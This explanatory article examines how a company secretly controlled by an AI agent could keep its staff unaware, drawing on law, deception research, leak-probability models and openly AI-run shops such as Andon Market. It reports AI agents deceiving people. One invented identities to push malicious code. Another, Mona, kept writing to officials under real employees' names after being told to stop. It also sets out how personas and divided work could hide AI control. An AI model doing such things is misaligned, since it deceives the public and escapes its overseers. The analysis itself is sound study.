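# Unwitting employees and managers of a company secretly run by an AI

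## The scenario and what staff might not know

An AI-controlled company is a company in which an AI agent makes the decisions and answers to no human, whatever the company's legal documents say. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a bank account. The company could have a registration number, a website and paying customers like any other. The agent would need to hire people for tasks that software cannot do, such as unloading a van, signing a lease in front of a notary or meeting a supplier in person. These employees would have the usual contracts, payslips and colleagues, and might not know that they were working for an AI.

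Nobody has publicly identified a company secretly run by an AI, but several of the parts exist. AI agents already hire and manage people. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, an agent hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a dismissal there. In April 2026, Meow Technologies announced a banking service that, by the company's account in the Miami Herald, lets an agent open an account, complete the identity checks and pay contractors from a single prompt. Agents also sometimes act outside their instructions. PBS reported on one that made up identities to try to trick people into installing malicious code. An invented human identity with a name, a history and accounts is called a persona, and staff at an AI-controlled company might deal with little besides personas.

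It makes little difference to the staff whether the agent escaped from its owner or someone started it and then abandoned it.

### A company with no human in charge

Lawyers wrote about companies run by AI before any AI agent was capable of running one. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) discusses "legal entities that have no human controllers". Under its strict test, an algorithm controls a company only if it makes the company's decisions without human participation. A human may have written the program but must no longer be able to modify it.

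The legal route that LoPucki examined came from another law professor, Shawn Bayern. A person forms two limited liability companies, each with an operating agreement that gives software control of the company. The person then makes each company a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, as the statutes require, and no human owns either of them. LoPucki doubted Bayern's broader claim that a company could continue with no members, but accepted that the circular arrangement would work.

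Whether courts would accept this is unsettled. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), the founder of Norm Ai and Delaware's secretary of state, recalled a 2023 argument that several states have no law that clearly stops an AI agent from running a company without any human in charge. Existing laws might still prevent this. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). But that rule only guarantees that a human is named on the papers. LoPucki counted a company as algorithmic even if human directors sign everything, as long as they follow the software's instructions and have neither the right nor the ability to control it.

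The controller of a company is whoever or whatever actually directs it, as opposed to its named owners and officers. In an AI-controlled company, the controller is an AI agent. In an AI-run business, an agent handles daily management, but known humans own the business and can stop it. Andon Market is an AI-run business, since a company called Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) described a plan by the start-up Skyfall AI to create another by buying a company and giving an AI real authority to double its revenue. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable humans would have to own, because somebody must be traceable when an AI does harm. In an AI-controlled company, no such person can be traced.

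The closest public claim to a company secretly run by an AI dates from May 2026. JBizNews reported that ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, had announced that its agent Manfred formed an Ohio company, Aineko LLC, without being directly told to, and obtained a tax number for it. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* names Justice Conder as the developer behind ClawBank. Manfred's company does not meet the definition because a known human is behind the agent.

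### Three things staff may not know

Staff are unwitting if they do not know who controls the company or what their work is really for. They may not know that their manager is an AI, that no human directs that manager, or that their work serves a harmful end.

Any one of these can be true without the others. Andon Market has an AI manager, a human owner and, as far as anyone knows, no purpose beyond selling things. A front company, which does real or apparent business while hiding its controller or purpose, can have human managers and a human owner and still exist to launder money. An AI that controls a company might also give most of its staff a human boss. It could hire an experienced operations manager, send instructions by email under a persona, and leave that manager to run the warehouse. The warehouse staff would be right to believe that their boss was a person, but they couldn't tell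 from that who controlled the company.

For the same reason, an employee can discover one of these facts without discovering the rest. Suppose an employee works out that the regional manager, who writes friendly messages and never turns on a camera, is software. The obvious conclusion is that the owners are saving money on managers, and it is sensible because human-owned firms already do this. The practice is usually called algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or dismiss workers. Quartz's *The rise of the AI 'algorithmic boss'* describes companies that use it to spot underperformance and rank job candidates, and PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) reports a study that found AI agents on company org charts. An employee who has read a few such stories could easily explain the software manager without suspecting that an AI runs the company.

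Even AI disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI, leaves the question of ownership open. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reproduces a job post from February 2026 in which an AI agent offers to pay someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona. Anyone who reads the post learns that an AI is hiring and that a human is behind it. The worker could check this because David was supposed to be at the door, but staff at a company whose owner lives abroad and prefers email have no such way to check.

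People who investigate hidden ownership professionally also assume that a human is ultimately in control. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines a company's "beneficial owner" as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. LoPucki notes that this definition "does not contemplate" algorithmic entities. If the rules for identifying owners are based on this assumption, a shop assistant will probably make it too. This is an inference, and it may become less reliable as more people read about agents like Manfred and find AI control less strange.

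Ignorance of a harmful purpose is different because it depends mostly on how the work is divided. In Krook's main example, a user tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent hires people through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, and they establish a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. The result is an illegal pyramid scheme, which the user never asked for. The freelancers might know that an AI hired them and still not see the scheme, since setting up a company is ordinary, lawful work. Staff can also discover the harm without realising that an AI is behind it, since a bookkeeper who finds the fraud will look for a human fraudster.

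English criminal law calls a person an innocent agent if someone else uses them to commit a crime without their knowledge. Krook gives the example of an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, unaware, handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, not the wife. But a hired worker who suspects something and takes a "don't ask questions" approach may be guilty through wilful ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would make one's conduct harder to justify. A person who "did not know" may therefore have had no way of knowing or may have taken some care not to find out, and an outsider may not be able to tell which.

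An AI-controlled company need not have a harmful purpose. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, because nobody can jail an algorithm, but also noted that the legal scholars who knew of the possibility mostly viewed it favourably. An agent might run an honest courier firm and spend the profits on computing power. The couriers' own work would involve no wrongdoing for them to notice, though they might still care a great deal about where the money went.

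### What a gig worker, an employee and a manager can each see

How much people could find out depends on their role. A gig worker who does a single task sees the least, only a description, a price, a name on an account and perhaps a few messages. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 job posts publicly visible on 20 February 2026 on RentAHuman, a marketplace built so that AI agents could hire people. Of these, 99 had come in through software connections instead of the ordinary web page. The number posted by AIs could be higher or lower, since a human can use a software connection and a program can fill in a web page. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that had used software connections. Mehta and Deshkumar write that workers had "no reliable signal" of whether they were working for a person, an AI agent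 or an automated pipeline.

A few accounts used display names that hinted at an AI employer, such as "Claude" or "Cursor Agent". But display names could change, and one account posted 20 jobs under three of them. Workers on RentAHuman had at least signed up to a site that advertised AI employers, so they had more warning than a freelancer on an ordinary platform would get. Still, they saw the task without the aim behind it. A single errand at the median rate of $25 gives a worker little information and no later chance to notice a problem.

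Employees who deal with a manager for months have many chances to discover that the manager is an AI. They learn whether the manager remembers what was agreed in March, replies at four in the morning or ever comes to the Christmas lunch. They see how the company responds when an employee's child is sick or the payroll is wrong. Most importantly, they compare notes with colleagues. But they don't normally see the share register, the bank statements or the messages the manager receives from above, so they would struggle to discover that the company has no human controller. Whether they would notice a harmful purpose depends on their job. Krook draws a comparison with corporate crime, which may involve thousands of employees, some of whom know nothing about it while others know everything.

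The manager who signs for the company sees its accounts and contracts, and deals with its bank, landlord and lawyers. LoPucki listed what hired people could do on behalf of an algorithm: open bank accounts, conduct interviews, meet customers and appear in court. According to LoPucki, a company with such people in place might be "virtually indistinguishable" from one that humans control. That may be true for a customer, but it is less obviously true for the manager, who can see where the profits go and whether any owner ever draws a dividend, visits or argues about strategy. Unlike a warehouse worker, the manager will also at some point have to give a bank the name of a human beneficial owner. This is a problem for an honest manager who can't connect that name to a real person.

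However, many people in this position are used to not knowing. LoPucki describes a large trade in nominee directors, who lend their names to companies and do as they are told. Their contracts typically provide that an "authorized person" will send instructions and that the client can end the arrangement at any time without giving a reason. The busiest have each held more than four thousand directorships. Delaware law, as LoPucki described it in 2018, required each corporation to give its registered agent the name of a human contact, but that contact did not have to know who the beneficial owner was. For a professional nominee, it is ordinary to know a client only through emails. The scenario is easiest to imagine in a private firm. In companies that sell shares to the public, investors expect prominent directors, and large shareholders must identify themselves. LoPucki thought that these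 disclosures might tip off astute observers.

A manager who can sign for a company can usually also stop a payment, refuse a contract or go to the police. The agent may be able to dismiss a manager who does this, as LoPucki observes of shareholders and directors. But a dismissal takes effect only if banks and courts treat it as valid, and the manager could by then have told them what was going on. An AI agent's control of a company would therefore depend partly on a few people continuing to follow instructions, either because they do not know where the instructions come from or because they have decided not to mind.

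### Three questions and the evidence for them

The scenario raises three questions about the people who work at the company. The first is whether remote work, personas and ordinary company paperwork would hide the AI controller from staff, and from which staff. The second is how long it would take before someone began to doubt the official story, and what would prompt the doubt. The third is whether pay, loyalty or ignorance would keep people at work, including those who had begun to wonder.

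No company is known to be secretly run by an AI, so the evidence has to come from situations that share some of the same features. Openly AI-run businesses show how people get along with an agent that hires and manages them, but their staff know of humans they can turn to. In experiments on telling an AI from a human, participants usually know that an AI may be present, which an unwitting employee does not. Cases of remote workers and whole firms with invented identities show how far a persona can get in real employment, though a human was behind each one. Front companies are the closest match for hidden purpose, since some of their staff did not know whom they served, but their controllers were also human. Whistleblowing records give some evidence of who notices wrongdoing and who reports it, but they miss the cases that nobody noticed. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of money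 or wilful ignorance, but only for small stakes and short periods. Other evidence comes from studies of how people treat a boss they know to be an AI, and from theory, particularly truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they are told until something specific triggers suspicion.

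## What scenarios and theories of deception predict

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, opened his 2017 book *Life 3.0* with a story about people who work for a secret AI project without knowing it. In the version *Nautilus* reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*, a group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI named Prometheus. The group uses it to make money, first by doing small online tasks and then by producing animated series for a streaming site. The group hires through shell companies. Its supposed film suppliers, in places like Yakutsk, actually employ only marketing and administrative staff, who tell anyone who asks that the production team is elsewhere and isn't giving interviews. Screenwriters develop real series and have never heard of Prometheus. Technicians at the group's data centres believe they run an ordinary cloud-computing business. Scientists think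 the research reports Prometheus writes for them come from colleagues at another site.

Humans are still in charge in this story. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet, read its advice on a computer they control and decide what to do with it. They also start the recruiting themselves because they don't trust Prometheus with it. The staff are misled about the purpose of their work, but they would be right to assume that a human directs the company. A company controlled by an AI would have to mislead its staff about who directs it as well.

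None of the hired staff finds out. Outsiders get closer, because the company's success leads people to speculate publicly that it has a powerful AI. The Omegas respond with disinformation and newly hired spokespeople. This is weak evidence about real employees because the plot depends on the secret lasting. But the story rests on a clear assumption that employees help to keep a secret, because they give the company faces and offices and make it easier to explain where its products come from.

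### Staff as cover and staff as leaks

In "rogue replication" scenarios, AI agents escape human control, earn money, obtain computing power and run copies of themselves. People who worry about these scenarios often assume that the agents would need few or no human employees. One argument is that ordinary AI projects are easier to track and shut down because they need employees, while a mostly autonomous AI might not need them. If that is right, an AI that starts hiring would be easier to track and shut down. Others point out that an AI might need people anyway, to take delivery of hardware or to be the public face of a start-up.

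The two views conflict less than they seem to. The manager who signs the lease provides the best cover and could also do the most damage by talking, while a courier who collects one parcel could tell the police little more than an address. A new employee makes the company look more normal from the first day, but the risk of a leak grows as the employee sees more of the business.

Dividing up the work is the usual way to use employees as cover without letting them learn enough to leak the secret. Suppose a technician at one of Tegmark's data centres wonders what the machines are for. The electricity bill is large, the racks are full and no customer ever visits. The same would be true of a normal cloud business that handled its sales remotely, so the technician has no reason to prefer a stranger explanation. Tegmark adds that a "confusing international network of subcontractors" lets most employees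 assume that others elsewhere are doing most of the work. Real organisations have also divided up work to keep secrets, including Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher-machine maker secretly owned by American and West German intelligence.

Tegmark's scientists are in a better position than the technicians to discover the secret. The reports they receive describe previously unknown physical effects, remarkable enough to make a person want to meet whoever wrote them. One phone call to the other site might reveal that nobody there wrote them. The division of work therefore protects the secret only as long as people at different sites don't compare notes.

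In a front company run by humans, a few people must know the whole plan in order to coordinate it, and any of them could talk. An AI controller could do the coordinating itself, so that no human ever saw more than a part of the plan. This is probably the biggest difference between a front company run by an AI and one run by humans. But it mostly hides the company's purpose, and a packer who doesn't know what the parcels are for might still notice something odd about the manager.

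### Why staff would believe what they hear

Whether the packer would notice depends partly on how people detect lies. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, built truth-default theory around the observation that people mostly don't try to. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people tend to believe each other and that the thought that they perhaps shouldn't doesn't even come to mind until something triggers it. Levine considers this sensible, since most people are honest most of the time and conversation would be impossible if everyone checked everything, but it does let an occasional liar get through.

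*How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) lists the theory's triggers for suspicion. People may become suspicious when they think the speaker has a motive to lie, when the speaker behaves as they imagine liars behave, when a statement contradicts itself or something they already know, or when a third party tells them something different. The trigger can come long after the lie, and it has to be strong enough to make someone start checking.

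Some of these triggers would work badly in an AI-controlled company. Employees can easily see why a boss might lie about bonuses or redundancies, but few would think of a reason for a boss to lie about being a person. A persona that exists only in emails also gives no nonverbal cues, such as fidgeting or avoiding eye contact. Contradictions and information from third parties seem more likely to raise suspicion. If the regional manager mentions spending Tuesday at the Leeds office, and the landlord says that nobody has unlocked that office since spring, an employee has a specific reason to doubt the manager's account.

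Even suspicious people lean towards belief. In Levine's first deception experiment, run with Steven McCornack and published in 1990, participants in the high-suspicion condition still judged too many statements to be true.

Chris Street's Adaptive Lie Detector theory offers a rival account of why people are so trusting. It treats belief as an informed guess, in which people assume honesty when they lack better information because most people are honest. The two theories make similar predictions in most situations, and Sánchez and colleagues did not try to decide between them. But they might predict different reactions to news that AI-controlled companies exist. If Street is right, the news would change the guess, and employees everywhere might become a little more sceptical. If Levine is right, most employees would go on believing their own manager until something at their own company seemed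 wrong.

People are not very good at judging honesty even when they try. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

That figure applies better to a job interview or a first phone call than to a year of working together. Bond and DePaulo included only studies of brief encounters between strangers, and left out those in which participants had training. Unlike employees, the participants couldn't look anything up, ask a colleague or wait a month to see whether a promise was kept. However, they had instructions to judge honesty, and an employee reading a friendly message about the holiday rota has none.

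### How real lies come out

In 2002, Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. Junger, Koning and colleagues (2023) give the main figures in *In their own words*. The students caught only 14.9% of the lies at the moment of telling. It took them more than a day to discover 60.3% of the lies, and more than a week to discover 39.7%. The main sources were other people (32%), physical evidence (18%) and unsolicited confessions (8%). Some lies came out through a combination of sources.

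Later studies mostly agree. A small meta-analysis that Sánchez and colleagues describe found that 82% of the clues people reported had nothing to do with how the liar behaved. In their own study, 25 Spanish students filled in a survey each time they caught a lie over ten weeks, which avoided some of the problems of relying on memory. The students reported 67 lies and had discovered 61% of them without suspecting anything beforehand. As a typical case, the researchers imagine a boyfriend who believes his girlfriend stayed in to study on Saturday and then sees a photograph of her at a party that day.

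The timing was less clear. These students caught 43% of the lies within ten minutes, a far higher share than Park's students remembered catching that quickly. The importance of outside evidence is also open to dispute. In *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, Sánchez and Masip (2020) asked 70 students how they had caught lies in the past, and the students mentioned behaviour more often than outside evidence. The results may differ because odd behaviour often starts a suspicion and outside evidence settles it. Researchers agree more that outside information helps. Across eight experiments by Pete Blair and colleagues, accuracy rose from 57% to 75% when people knew something about the context as well as the speaker's behaviour.

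These studies cannot include lies that nobody discovered. They also deal mainly with lies between friends, partners and relatives, who share a social circle. The girlfriend's lie failed because somebody else at the party had a camera. A persona has no friends to post photographs and no former colleagues to meet at a conference, so some of the most common ways to discover a lie would be missing. An employee could notice that the persona lacks these connections, but this is easier to overlook than a photograph that contradicts its story.

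Research on fraud also suggests that people are fairly good at recognising a trick they have already heard of. Many people have heard of phishing, but far fewer have heard of a company with no human in charge, so they may be less likely to recognise one. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands about fraud, most of it online, and asked 958 "near victims" why they hadn't fallen for an attempt. Of these, 69% said they had recognised the fraud because they knew about such things, while only 7.8% had looked for more information and 2.2% had contacted their bank or credit card company. Knowledge of fraud was also the only strategy associated with a lower chance of becoming a victim.

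### From odd signs to the right explanation

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this familiarity could make. It describes how far a set of signs should change a person's mind:

odds after seeing the signs = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signs are if the suspicion is true than if it is false. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

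Suppose that an employee's manager has never appeared on camera, and that this is 5 times as likely at an AI-controlled company as elsewhere. The manager also answers long questions within seconds at any hour (6 times as likely), and nobody at the company has ever met an owner (5 times as likely). If these signs are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 5 × 6 × 5 = 150.

An employee who thinks one company in 10,000 is AI-controlled starts with odds of 1 to 9,999. The signs raise these to 150 to 9,999, a probability of about 1.5%. This employee should be curious, but would be right to think the company is most likely just an odd place to work. Another employee, who has read about several real cases and thinks one company in 100 is AI-controlled, starts at 1 to 99 and ends at 150 to 99, a probability of about 60%. Both have seen the same signs, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

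The first publicised case might therefore do more to expose other AI-controlled companies than many strange emails would. Until then, a sensible employee could notice plenty of odd signs and still reject the idea that an AI runs the company.

The ratio of 150 is also too high. Signs like these tend to come together, since a shy human manager might avoid both the camera and the Christmas lunch, so the employee shouldn't treat them as independent and multiply their ratios. A more serious problem is that the company might be a human-owned firm that uses algorithmic management. A manager who stays off camera and replies instantly is about equally probable in both kinds of company, and only the missing owner helps to distinguish them. If there were a hundred such firms for every AI-controlled company, a ratio of 5 would leave the odds of AI control at 5 to 100, a probability of slightly under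 5%, even for an employee who was certain that the manager was software.

### From one worker to a whole workforce

A company has many employees, and it may take only one of them to expose it. In a second illustrative calculation, an employee has a 0.5 chance of noticing something odd in a given year. An employee who does has a 0.3 chance of becoming suspicious instead of shrugging it off, then a 0.2 chance of finding the right explanation, and then a 0.5 chance of reporting it to someone who could act. Multiplying these gives each employee a 1.5% chance per year of completing all four steps.

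Evidence on actual reporting rates could greatly change the estimate for the last step, which may look easy. Accusing someone of lying on the spot can be risky, especially if the accuser is wrong, as ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out, and proof often takes time and information from other people. An employee who says that the boss doesn't exist risks looking ridiculous, while saying that the boss lied about the budget risks an awkward meeting.

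If each of n workers independently has a chance q of exposing the company within a year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 1.5%, that is about 14% for 10 staff, 53% for 50 and 95% for 200. In its strongest form, the argument that staff will leak the secret is that a large enough workforce will contain someone who isn't trusting, busy or timid, even if nearly everyone else is.

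But the workers are not independent, because they read the same news, hear the same official story and work with the same personas. The third step is the most likely to fail for everyone at once, since an idea that hasn't occurred to one employee probably hasn't occurred to the others either. Suppose the 0.2 applies to whole companies instead of individuals. At one company in five, the staff are familiar with the idea of an AI-controlled company and anyone who becomes suspicious gets the explanation right, while at the other four nobody gets it right. The average worker's chance is still 1.5%, but the chance of exposure is now 11% for 10 staff and 20% for 50 or more. Extra employees would raise it further only if they brought different knowledge or saw different parts of the business.

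An employee who guesses that an AI runs the company can share the idea with the whole office over lunch, which would make exposure much more likely. But colleagues can also talk each other out of the idea by agreeing that head office has always been odd.

These calculations are about people who don't know the secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled people who do. Grimes wanted to know how long very large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could last before an insider gave them away, deliberately or by accident. If N people know the secret and each has a yearly chance p of leaking it, the probability of exposure within *t* years is

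L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, later changed the equation for groups that grow or shrink, but this version still holds when N stays constant.

Grimes estimated p, the leak rate per person per year, from three exposed secrets. The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme lasted about six years, and up to 30,000 people could have known about it. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, lasted 25 years after it became unethical and involved up to 6,700 people. Faulty forensic work at the FBI lasted six years and involved 500 people. The first two cases give a rate of about 0.000004, and the FBI case gives about 0.00025. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calculated that at the lower rate, if nearly 53,000 public health workers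 were all hiding a COVID hoax, it would take 171 weeks to reach an even chance of exposure.

The table compares the illustrative figures with Grimes's higher leak rate, for a company where every employee knows the secret.

| Staff | Unwitting, independent | Unwitting, shared blind spot | All know the secret (Grimes's higher rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 53% | 20% | 1.2% |
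| 200 | 95% | 20% | 4.7% |

*Chance of exposure within one year.*

It seems unlikely that unwitting workers would be so much more likely to expose a secret than insiders who know all of it. Some of the gap comes from Grimes's method, which deliberately counts everyone who might have known and so spreads each leak over more people and makes p smaller. For example, only 28 FBI analysts did the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal, and putting 28 into the same formula instead of 500 gives a rate of about 0.4% a year. Insiders also have careers to protect, oaths to keep and their own guilt to hide, while an unwitting warehouse worker has made no promise of secrecy. On the other hand, Grimes used only secrets that came out, which may make the estimates of p too high. Insiders also already know the secret, so they don't need to notice, suspect or explain anything. On balance, 1.5% a year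 looks high for an unwitting worker, and the 95% in the table is better read as an upper end than as a forecast.

Grimes's model has a more basic limit here. It counts only people with adequate knowledge of the deception towards N, and an AI-controlled company might have no such people. With N at zero, the formula gives no chance of a leak. The usual reason for doubting large conspiracies, that somebody always talks, therefore applies only once an employee has worked out that an AI runs the company. A bank or tax office could still discover the deception, but Grimes left out discovery by outsiders.

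Even then, talking may not be enough. Between 1992 and 1997, Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic problems, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors, who ignored them. If an employee of an AI-controlled company followed the normal procedure and wrote to head office, the AI would receive the letter.

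## Businesses openly run by AI agents and the people they hired

An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It chose the stock, hired the staff and tells them when to come in. Employees who have a complaint about Luna can take it to Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who run Andon Labs, the company that owns the shop. An employee of a company secretly run by an AI would have no such people to go to, but the two jobs are otherwise alike. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, Backlund said he and Petersson wanted to see how AI models behave in situations the two expect to become common. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona and keeps an agent called Bengt in its own office, and both agents have hired people.

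Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the San Francisco shop and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. It told Luna to set up a shop there and run it profitably. The shop opened on 1 April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. Luna watches it through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone. According to Moneywise, customers pick up an old-fashioned telephone and tell Luna what they are buying, and the total appears on an iPad.

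It is unclear how much of this Luna does alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name from the shop's first fortnight, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. Luna ordered tinned seafood and changed work schedules by itself, and went to "the Board" when a checkout tool broke. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* concluded in August that every consequential decision had followed a human prompt. The two accounts can both be right if decisions like ordering tinned seafood don't count as consequential.

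### Interviews with the camera off

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews with its camera off. The calls lasted five to 15 minutes, and some applicants got an offer after just one. The Next Web reports that Luna did not always say it was an AI unless the applicant asked. Luna said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

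Nobody had told Luna to hide that it was an AI, and it admitted this when an applicant asked. But an applicant who didn't ask could get through an interview, and perhaps receive an offer, without being told.

The interviews don't show how many applicants noticed that they were talking to an AI. Those who asked had presumably noticed something. Others may have guessed but kept quiet, since it is risky to ask a human interviewer "are you a real person?" A few knew before the call, including computer science students who had applied out of curiosity. Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience. The interviews also differ from laboratory tests, where participants know they will have to judge whether they are dealing with an AI or a human.

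These cases show that an AI agent needed only a voice and an email address to recruit shop staff through an ordinary jobs site. Any new employee at Andon Market who did not already know about Luna would almost certainly have found out on the first day, when customers started picking up the telephone to talk to it.

### Leave, lateness and a dismissal

Luna was a very lenient manager, and later wrote of its own conduct, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." Across Andon Labs' two businesses, Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals, according to Andon Labs figures reported by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a second-hand summary of the same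 research. When an employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, Luna agreed, which may have broken California labour law. Luna also offered to send an employee money through the payment app Venmo, where it had no account.

One employee tested this leniency more than the others. Under the staff handbook Luna had written six days before hiring this employee, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone. Luna recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The employee also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

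The rules did not help because the handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to run "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna found the rules and, according to TechFeed, suggested a verbal caution. A researcher pointed out that several formal conversations had already taken place and one had ended in a written warning. Luna then went through the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the employee the news in a conversation, so a human had to deliver it.

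The accounts disagree on some points. The Next Web reports that Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, which is hard to reconcile with the account of 27 late arrivals and no warnings. LobsterBlog reports that the manager made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. But in every version, the employee's job was safe until a human raised the subject.

To say that Luna fired somebody would therefore overstate its role. Humans raised the possibility, supplied a fact that Luna had missed and held the final conversation. But the prompts did not entirely dictate the answer, since AI models disagreed when Andon Labs replayed the same situation. It tested seven models three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, while one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. In a further test, the older GPT-4o chose dismissal in only a fifth of its runs.

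Luna was just as lenient with an applicant for the vacancy. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring the applicant despite several reasons for concern, and they treated a long list of previous jobs as a sign of broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded them what had happened with the last employee, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the references, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs then insisted on at least one reference, and the applicant did not get the job.

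Nobody would step in like this at an AI-controlled company. With an agent like Luna in charge, the employee who came in late would probably still work there, along with the replacement. Such leniency could delay discovery, since people who get every day off they ask for have little reason to look for somebody above their manager. It could also ruin the company. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 in about five months. At that rate, the remaining money would run out in about eight months. Petersson blamed the losses on Luna's leniency and lack of business sense.

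A company run this badly might close before anyone found out who ran it, or it might fail to pay wages, which would give its employees a strong reason to ask who owns it. Andon Market's staff don't face the problem of unpaid wages, because Andon Labs guarantees their pay whatever the shop earns.

### What the staff said about their boss

Days after the announcement, Pirate Wires (2026) visited the shop and spoke to an employee who had worked there part-time since it opened. He called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and Luna "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him, and he said the former colleague had been unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna could not make the shop profitable.

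This remark is useful for judging the scenario because the AI manager had made so little impression after more than four months. Employees who barely deal with a manager have few chances to catch it contradicting itself. A human who owned several shops and rarely visited might make just as little impression.

Other staff seem to have felt differently. Ynetnews reports that people who had worked under Luna found the experience "nauseating" and "disgusting", but its account is second-hand and does not name them. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* calls Luna "kind, but sometimes dumb", attributing the description to employees and Andon Labs together. Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, so one contented employee and a few disgusted ones might be most of the workforce. Polls on AI bosses give a better idea of how people in general would feel.

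A barista in Stockholm told Euronews (2026) that Mona was "surprisingly a good boss" who was communicative and gave staff a lot of freedom. Because these people knew their boss was an AI, they had an explanation for its oddities and could tolerate or enjoy them.

### The Hall of Shame

*The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) describes how human baristas brew the coffee and serve the orders at the Stockholm café. Mona handles most of what customers don't see. It applied for the permits, advertised for baristas on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed them by phone and decided whom to hire.

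Mona had trouble with ordering. In the first week of stocktaking, it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the Hall of Shame. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog post that quotes Andon Labs, lists 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk among the items on the shelf.

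The shelf is a good example of employees sharing what they have noticed. A barista who opens one box of gloves might blame a typing error, but the whole collection shows anyone who works there that the manager does not know what the café needs. In a company secretly run by an AI, a shelf like this could make employees suspicious. However, they would naturally conclude that the manager had never been to the café, which would be true but would not reveal that the manager was software.

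Mona's dealings with the authorities had the same weakness. It applied to the police for permission to put seats outside and attached its own sketch of the area, although it had never seen the street. The police sent the sketch back for revision.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that, for another application, Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did it again under another employee's name. The officials had less chance than the baristas to work out who was writing to them, because each email carried the name of a real person at a real company and only the authorship was false.

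Like Luna's silence in the interviews, Mona's use of real people's names had an ordinary business motive. Luna was trying to attract good applicants, and Mona was trying to get a quick reply. Neither was trying to hide an AI-controlled company, but both left people with a false or incomplete idea of whom they were dealing with. An agent that did run a company alone might therefore mislead its staff without planning to stay secret, because each small deception made some task easier. But borrowing a real person's name is easier to expose than inventing a persona, because an official can call the colleague whose name was used.

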